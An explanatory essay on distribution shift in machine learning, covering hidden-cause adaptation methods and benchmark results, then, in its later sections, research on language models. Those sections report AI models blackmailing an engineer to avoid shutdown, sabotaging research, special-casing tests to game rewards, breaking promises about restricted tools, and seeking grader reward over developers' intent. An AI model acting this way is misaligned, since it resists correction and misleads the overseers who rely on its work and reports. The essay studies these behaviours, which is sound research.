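Hidden causes are a more basic difficulty, because the method assumes the data contain every variable in the graph. If the asthma records showed who received intensive care, the method would correctly attribute the rise in deaths to how hospitals assign that care. Without that information, it would attribute the rise to a change in how asthma affects death. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) suggests treating such a result as a warning. If a variable's distribution changes while its recorded causes stay the same, a hidden factor may be responsible.

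### Recovering a hidden group from a proxy

If a hidden cause has become more or less common but its effects are unchanged, it may be possible to correct the predictions without any new labels. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, start from this formula, which extends the prior correction for label shift to a hidden group u:

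P_dep(Y|X) is proportional to Σ P(Y|X, u) · P_train(u|X) · P_dep(u) / P_train(u)

Everything on the right involves the hidden group, so the method first has to recover that group from a proxy. In the example of lighters and coughs, suppose the training data record whether people have an ashtray at home, but not whether they smoke. Suppose also that 70% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have an ashtray. The table gives shares of all the people in the training data.

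| | Whether or not they cough | And cough |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 50% |
| Have an ashtray | 40% | 32% |
| Carry a lighter | 50% | 37% |
| Have both | 29% | 25.3% |

Each number in the first column is the sum of a part from smokers and a part from non-smokers. In the second column, each part has been multiplied by its group's cough rate. If λ is the cough rate of one group, subtracting λ times the first column from the second removes that group entirely. Only the other group is left, and within it lighters and ashtrays are independent, so "everyone" times "both" must equal "ashtray" times "lighter":

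(0.5 − λ) · (0.253 − 0.29λ) = (0.32 − 0.4λ) · (0.37 − 0.5λ)

This simplifies to λ² − λ + 0.09 = 0, whose solutions are 0.9 and 0.1, the cough rates of smokers and non-smokers. The remaining entries show that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers carry lighters. In deployment, 26% of people carry a lighter, so the share of smokers must be (0.26 − 0.2)/0.6 = 10%. The formula then gives a 35% chance of a cough for someone with a lighter, which is correct.

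With more than two groups, the equation becomes an eigenvalue problem. If the inputs themselves affect the outcome, the training data must also contain a "concept", a variable through which their whole effect passes. One example is a doctor's summary of a patient's record. The method also makes these assumptions:

- Only the sizes of the hidden groups change, and every group in deployment also occurs in training.
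- The proxy is related to the other variables only through the hidden group. An ashtray that made people cough would break this rule.
- The groups differ in their outcome rates, and the inputs and the proxy each have at least as many possible values as there are groups.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested a neural-network version in a simulation where one hidden group grew from 10% of cases in training to 90% in deployment.

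| Method | AUROC in deployment |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.686 |
| Importance weighting for covariate shift | 0.327 |
| Weighting by the true change in label frequency | 0.685 |
| Adaptation through the proxy and concept | 0.813 |
| Adaptation with the hidden group known | 0.917 |
| Training on labelled deployment data | 0.919 |

The corrections for covariate shift and label shift did not help, because neither assumption was true. The proxy method closed a little over half of the gap. A version of the network that ignored the causal structure did no better than standard training, and a direct generalisation of the calculation above did worse when the proxy was very noisy. The study includes no real data. Developers usually cannot test the assumptions, because nobody observes the hidden group.

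### One proxy or several domains

Prashant and colleagues dispense with the concept variable. Their method needs either a proxy or unlabelled data from several domains in addition to the labelled training data. It works in three steps:

1. Train a network to predict the proxy (or the domain) from the inputs, but force it to do so through a small set of probabilities, one for each hidden group.
2. Train a "mixture of experts", which has a separate final layer for each group. Its prediction is the average of the experts' predictions, weighted by the group probabilities.
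3. In deployment, estimate the new group sizes from unlabelled inputs and adjust the weights. The experts stay the same.

The first step can recover the groups only if each group has some inputs that clearly belong to it. Suppose that, for every group, at least one input belongs to it with probability η or higher. The error in the recovered probabilities is then at most a constant times (1 − η)/(2η − 1). This expression is about 0.06 when η = 0.95, but it rises to 2 when η = 0.6, which makes the bound too loose to be informative.

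On simulated data with a proxy, the method was 89.6% accurate, compared with 48.4% for standard training. The team also used US census data with one column removed to serve as the hidden cause. In three of the tasks, one hidden group made up 5% of the training data but 95% of the test data.

| Task | Hidden column | Standard training | Best other method | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
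| Employment | Disability | 67.0% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Income | State | 80.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| Moving house | State | 75.5% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Public insurance | Age | 77.6% | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Long commute | State | 55.2% | 56.2% | 65.8% |

The mixture of experts came first in every task, although three of its competitors had access to the hidden column in training. The gain on the moving-house task is within the margin of error. The income result is less impressive than it looks, because 90% of the test cases came from Puerto Rico, where few people earn more than $50,000. Based on the shares of high earners in Liu and colleagues' data, a model that predicted that nobody earns more than $50,000 would score between 83% and 88%.

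The tests also favoured the method, because the researchers created the shifts by changing the mix of groups, as the method assumes, and used artificial proxies for age and commuting. The method would fail if the relation between inputs and outcome changed within a group, or if a new group appeared in deployment. It also assumes a limited number of distinct groups, so it does not suit a hidden cause that varies continuously.

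For numerical outcomes, García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2024), in *Generative Invariance*, instead assume that the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus an unrecorded part, and that the covariance K between the inputs and the unrecorded part stays the same. With one input, the best slope for prediction in a hospital is b + K/V, where b is the input's causal effect and V is its variance there. If two hospitals with variances of 1 and 4 have slopes of 2 and 1.25, then b and K are both 1. A third hospital with a variance of 2 therefore needs a slope of 1.5, which can be calculated without outcome data from that hospital. But K usually changes when a hidden group becomes rarer, as smokers did in the example, so the method is better suited to shifts that leave K unchanged.

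### Language models and 32 labels

If no proxy is available, a few labels from the new domain may help. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They wrote each row of census data as text, such as "The age is 45", and used a language model to convert it into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. They trained a small neural network on 20,000 people from one state to predict the outcome from these numbers, then adjusted it with 32 labelled people from another state. They used 32 more to choose the training settings.

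Three tasks, each with every ordered pair of 51 places (the 50 states and one other), gave 7,650 shifts. The team compared 22 methods in 261,000 configurations. The next table shows how often the embedding method came first, counting only the pairs where the best method beat the second best by more than one point.

| Task | Without adjustment | After adjustment with 32 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
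| Moving house | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

The labels helped most where P(Y|X) had changed most. For public insurance, they raised macro F1, which weights both outcomes equally, by an average of 1.2 points over all pairs and 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the largest concept shifts. On those 500 pairs, the adjusted model beat XGBoost by 2.2 points. Using all 64 labels to choose settings instead was much less effective for moving house and public insurance, but almost as effective for income.

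An embedding is calculated from the recorded columns, so it contains no new information about a person. Two people with identical rows get identical embeddings, even if a hidden cause gives them different risks. The language model can contribute general knowledge about what the columns mean, which may make the new relation easier to learn from a few examples.

The team also tried adding text about each state's economy, with mixed results. This is unsurprising, since each model was trained on a single state, where the added text was the same for everyone. The model therefore could not learn how differences between states affect the outcome until it was given the 32 labels.

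Thirty-two labels can therefore be enough to reduce a drop in accuracy, but they are far too few to measure it. With 32 test cases, the standard deviation of an accuracy estimate can be almost 9 percentage points. The evidence that the adjustment works comes from averages over hundreds of pairs of states, but a developer with 32 labels from one new state could not confirm that it had worked there.

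### Do methods built for robustness beat standard training?

Specialised methods usually do not beat standard training, or do not do so consistently. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) reviews the benchmarks for tabular data and for changes over time. Besides TableShift and Liu and colleagues' study, it covers Wild-Tab, which compared ten methods on three large datasets, and Wild-Time, which tested 13 methods on shifts over time. No specialised method consistently beat standard training in any of the four.

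Their own method did better by learning from simulated shifts. They generated about 30 million small datasets from random causal graphs in which a few relations changed over time, and trained a network to predict later cases from earlier ones. Given a new dataset with dates, the network makes predictions without further training.

| Results on later periods | Best existing method | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
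|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 8 synthetic datasets | 66.5% | 75.4% |
| Accuracy, 10 real datasets | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| AUROC, 10 real datasets | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error, 10 real datasets | 0.083 | 0.062 |

On real data, the network was better calibrated and slightly more accurate than the best existing method, but it ranked cases no better. The gain was larger on synthetic data, partly because the shifts in those datasets were stronger. The network can extend a trend visible in the training period, but this does not let it predict a sudden change such as a new law.

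### Matching the remedy to the shift

Importance weighting and prior correction suit pure covariate shift and pure label shift. Other changes call for different remedies.

| Remedy | What it can address | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Predicted risks that are too high or too low across the board | The new outcome frequency, or some new labels | The order of the risks has changed |
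| Recording a missing variable | A hidden cause that has become more or less common | The variable in both training and deployment data | Its effect has changed, or it takes values absent from training |
| Fixing the measurement | New instruments, codes or definitions | Knowledge of how each site produces its data | The new records have lost information |
| Retraining | A changed mechanism, or inputs absent from the old data | Enough labels from after the change | The relation changes again, or the labels reflect treatment decisions |
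| Declining to deploy | Changes that nobody can measure or correct in time | Another way to make the decision | The alternative is worse than the model |

Recalibration is easy, but it can hide errors for particular groups. In the asthma example, multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor would raise the average prediction to the new death rate of 10.2%. The model would then predict 7.4% for asthmatics, whose true risk is 18.5%, and 10.5% for everyone else, whose true risk is 9.25%. It would look well calibrated overall but still rank asthmatics as safer than other patients. Recording who receives intensive care would correct this, much as adding the English-ability column removed most of the drop for Puerto Rico.

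Measurement faults are worth ruling out before retraining a model, because retraining may build the fault into it. Many organisations record where each feature comes from and how it is processed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that engineers can use these records to trace a fault to a table or processing step, but not to measure how much it harms the model's predictions. The paper therefore tests data faults and population changes together.

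Retraining is the most general repair for a changed mechanism, but the new labels have to measure the outcome the model is meant to predict. In the asthma example, a model retrained at the second hospital would still not learn the risk patients would face at home, and its predictions would become wrong again if that hospital changed its policy.

A long wait for labels can rule out both monitoring and retraining. The dementia model predicts an outcome two years ahead, so a clinic that installs it today would wait two years for the first complete labels. If the clinic doesn't know whether its prescribing habits match those in the training data, it can run the model without showing doctors the predictions until the outcomes are in, or not use it at all. It could also test the model on its own past patients, as long as its prescribing and measurements have not changed since then.

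## Does the same thing happen in large language models?

A large language model starts out as an ordinary predictor trained on inputs and labels. In pretraining, the input is a stretch of text and the label is the next word or piece of a word. The labels are correct by definition, since the next word is whatever the author wrote. Developers then train the model further with supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL). In RL the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or a program that runs tests.

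### What broad data can and cannot supply

Pretraining text covers so many subjects, styles and periods that few requests are entirely new. Such broad training data therefore leaves fewer cases where training and use don't overlap, which is the condition that makes importance weighting impossible. In image recognition, where the effect is easier to measure, broader training data has narrowed the gap but not closed it, as the 2025 models' results on the second ImageNet test set showed.

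Training on a broad range of text doesn't supply a cause that the question leaves out. The top rate of income tax, for example, depends on the country and the year. If a user asks for it without giving either, the best the model can do is weight the possible answers by how often each fits such a question in its training text. The formula for hidden causes describes the same weighting. The user can avoid the problem by adding the country and year, which is easier than adding a column to a census. But that won't help if the tax law changed after the developer collected the training text, unless the user also supplies the new law.

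A recent example of distribution shift in a broadly trained model comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2025 it tested models in fictional dilemmas where, for example, they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude 4 models sometimes did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with tools such as email. The training had been enough while people mostly used the models for conversation.

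Pretraining did cover situations like the dilemmas, but mostly in fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as a science fiction writer would. In one of the dilemmas, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on 14 million tokens (word pieces) of stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

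They also considered whether the safety training had rewarded the wrong behaviour, or whether training for skills such as coding had caused the misbehaviour as a side effect. They rejected both explanations, partly because misbehaviour kept falling when they continued with RL. But that RL used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so the fall is little evidence about the side effects of training for other skills.

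Broad training text also makes test scores harder to interpret, because it may already contain the test questions. Suppose it contains 200 of a test's 1,000 questions, and a model answers 95% of those correctly but only 60% of the others. The model scores 67% on the test but would answer only 60% of users' new questions correctly. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot measure the overlap for the leading models. Kutasov and colleagues avoided one form of overlap by experimenting on models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas.

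Developers can also create a similar problem on purpose. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios.

### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. A program can do this by recognising a test's inputs and returning the expected outputs, which programmers call special-casing. The usual explanation is that a faulty grader rewarded such behaviour in training. Three users of the forum LessWrong, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether it can also arise when training includes no hacks at all:

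1. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by special-casing the wrong one.
2. They added a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's request, telling the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case. It did so in 28% of its answers.
3. They sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones, which they checked with a language model and by hand. This left 146 examples.
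4. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the system prompt removed.
5. They tested it on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model special-cased significantly more often than the original. When the team left the system prompt in the training examples, special-casing fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers.

The labels in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* were perfect only in the sense that no answer special-cased a test. Not every program was correct. One of ten randomly chosen solutions is meant to count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it returns 0 for the list 1, 0, which needs one swap.

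The labels also put no constraint on how the model reached an answer. Half of the training answers mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one, the model considered a workaround for the incorrect tests before writing the honest program. Some invented numbers show how such examples could increase hacking:

| | Answers that discuss the tests | Special-cased, if they do | Special-cased, if they don't | Special-cased overall |
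|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before training | 10% | 60% | 2% | 7.8% |
| Model A, after training | 50% | 30% | 1% | 15.5% |
| Model B, before training | 90% | 60% | 2% | 54.2% |
| Model B, after training | 90% | 30% | 1% | 27.1% |

Training halves the rate of special-casing both among answers that discuss the tests and among those that don't. Model A's overall rate still doubles, because many more of its answers now discuss the tests, and those answers special-case more often. Model B already discussed the tests in nearly every answer, so its overall rate falls.

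The team found this pattern when they trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Special-casing rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, removing the system prompt led to more special-casing than keeping it. This is also evidence against a purely "subliminal" effect, in which training data pass on a trait through patterns that affect only models with the same origin. Such an effect may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the increase was largest.

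Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would be a more direct test, and the team agreed with readers that it would be valuable. They confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack rewards today.

The deleted system prompt was an ordinary hidden cause, since it affected the answers but was missing from the training data. The examples made it look as if a neutral request leads to talk about passing tests. But the training and test problems came from the same distribution. A model that had fully learned the training distribution would never special-case. With only 146 examples, GPT-4o-mini seems to have picked up the style of reasoning more readily than the honest conclusion.

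### Two aims with the same score

RL can leave the model's aim undetermined too. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to produce whatever it expects the grader to reward. Both aims lead to the same answers when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, compare this with Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks, which could base their predictions on the hospital instead of the lungs. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

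Their method changes those beliefs and observes what happens. They train two copies of a model on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then write programs, and the measure is

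grader gap = (share of comprehensions if the grader prefers them) − (share of comprehensions if the grader prefers loops)

Both copies have read about both styles, so drawing attention to comprehensions should not by itself produce a gap. A positive gap means that the grader's preference outweighs the users'.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models with known tendencies. The average gap was 33 points in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and 86 in a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. They also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model favoured the authority it had learned to please.

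They then examined snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from an RL run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. The grader's advantage over users and developers, averaged over three coding styles and 14 sets of tasks, tended to grow during the run. Gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little.

Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of about 300 trials in which the model broke its promise:

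| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 |

This is strong evidence that the late snapshot's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. It is weaker evidence about RL in general, because the snapshots come from a single run. It also does not show that correct rewards alone can produce reward-seeking, since the run's graders may have made mistakes. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after RL. So RL with automatically checked answers does not always have this effect.

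The usual remedy for a shortcut is to add counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may fail for reward-seeking. The grader's verdict is the reward in every training case, so a model that predicts the verdict correctly always does well. Fixing the grader's mistakes would stop RL from rewarding unintended behaviour, but seeking reward and doing the intended task would then lead to the same behaviour in every training case, so training could not select between them.

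### When does varied training favour reward-seeking?

RL can make a trait more common even if the grader doesn't score it. Suppose a model produces 100 answers, 50 of them correct, and 30 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones begin by restating the question. If training made the model imitate only its correct answers, the share that restate the question would rise from 50% to 60%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this effect in a small simulation where the reward depended only on an answer's quality. Traits became more common if they were positively correlated with quality and less common if they were negatively correlated with it.

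Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. A simpler model in the LessWrong post *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen. On each task,

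expected reward = p · S + (1 − p) · L

Here p is the share of answers that the model reaches by reasoning about the grader, S is the average reward of those answers, and L is the average reward of the rest, which depends on skills specific to the task. If training follows the slope of the expected reward, and p and L are equally easy to change, their log-odds initially grow at these rates:

p: p · (1 − p) · (S − L)

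L: (1 − p) · L · (1 − L)

If p = 0.001, S = 0.6 and L = 0.3, reasoning about the grader grows at a rate of about 0.0003 and the task-specific skill at about 0.21, which is 700 times as fast. On a single task, L reaches S long before reasoning about the grader becomes common, and that reasoning then has no advantage. If the same amount of training is split equally among 700 tasks and task-specific skills don't transfer, each skill receives only 1/700 of the training. If reasoning about the grader transfers fully, it benefits from all of the training, so it initially grows as fast as each task-specific skill.

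In the post's simulations, reward-seeking took more tasks to win when reasoning about the grader was rarer at the start. The model assumes that this reasoning raises the reward on average and transfers at least as well as other skills. The post calls some of the model's assumptions strong and unrealistic.

The argument applies to any strategy that transfers well, including arithmetic, as one reader of the post points out. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. Which motivation spreads also depends on what the model does before RL begins. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* notes that a trait cannot spread if it appears in none of the model's answers. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model tries first can determine what it learns.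 The random seed played a similar role in the underspecified image networks.

### Training that carried over

Kutasov and colleagues provide the main evidence that training can generalise well. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
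|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% or less |

Every example in the second row showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test, but misbehaviour fell by only a third. These examples didn't show why the behaviour was right. Many of the answers ignored the opportunity to misbehave, while those in the third row more often explained what was wrong with taking it.

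The advice examples were much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. They worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with 1/28 as many tokens. The model trained on them also had the best overall score on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on the test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits.

The success of the advice examples depended on more than their subject. In the last step of making them, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, higher than with plain examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas. The quality of the reasons seems to have mattered more than how closely the examples resembled the test.

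Kutasov and colleagues also made conversation-based RL tasks more varied by adding a wider range of system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Behaviour in the dilemmas then improved faster, by a small but significant margin.

This is compatible with Apollo Research's prediction. Training on varied tasks should favour whatever earns reward on all of them, which could be a general understanding of good behaviour or a habit of working out what the grader rewards. Kutasov and colleagues did not measure which their models learned, and they do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking. A useful next step would be to measure the grader gap before and after training on the advice examples. All of these results come from one company's models, so other developers may not get the same benefit.

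### How far the comparison with hidden causes goes

In both hospital models and language models, several rules can fit the same training data but give different results elsewhere. A hospital can start to record a hidden cause such as intensive care, because it is a fact about the patients. But no extra column in the training data would reveal whether a language model follows its developers or its grader, since that depends on the model itself. Reward-seeking is therefore more like underspecification than a hidden cause. The deleted system prompt is more like a hidden cause, because the team could have kept it in the data.

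Language models also have no fixed input X and outcome Y. A pneumonia patient either dies or survives, but a request can have many good answers, and what counts as good depends on what the developers want. The model's own words become part of its input. In the coding experiment, the model learned to produce reasoning as part of its output, and that reasoning then became part of the input from which it wrote the program. There is therefore no single P(Y|X) to compare between training and deployment, so methods that separate the drop in accuracy caused by different inputs from the drop caused by different outcomes for the same inputs do not carry over directly.

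In RL, the model also helps create its own training data. Suppose two strategies could work equally well with practice, but the model uses one in 99 of 100 answers. That strategy gets nearly all the practice, so it improves faster and becomes even more common. The retailer's vouchers also changed the data for its next model, but in RL this happens at every training step. If the model never uses the second strategy, reweighting its answers cannot help, just as importance weighting could not help when old people were missing from the training data.
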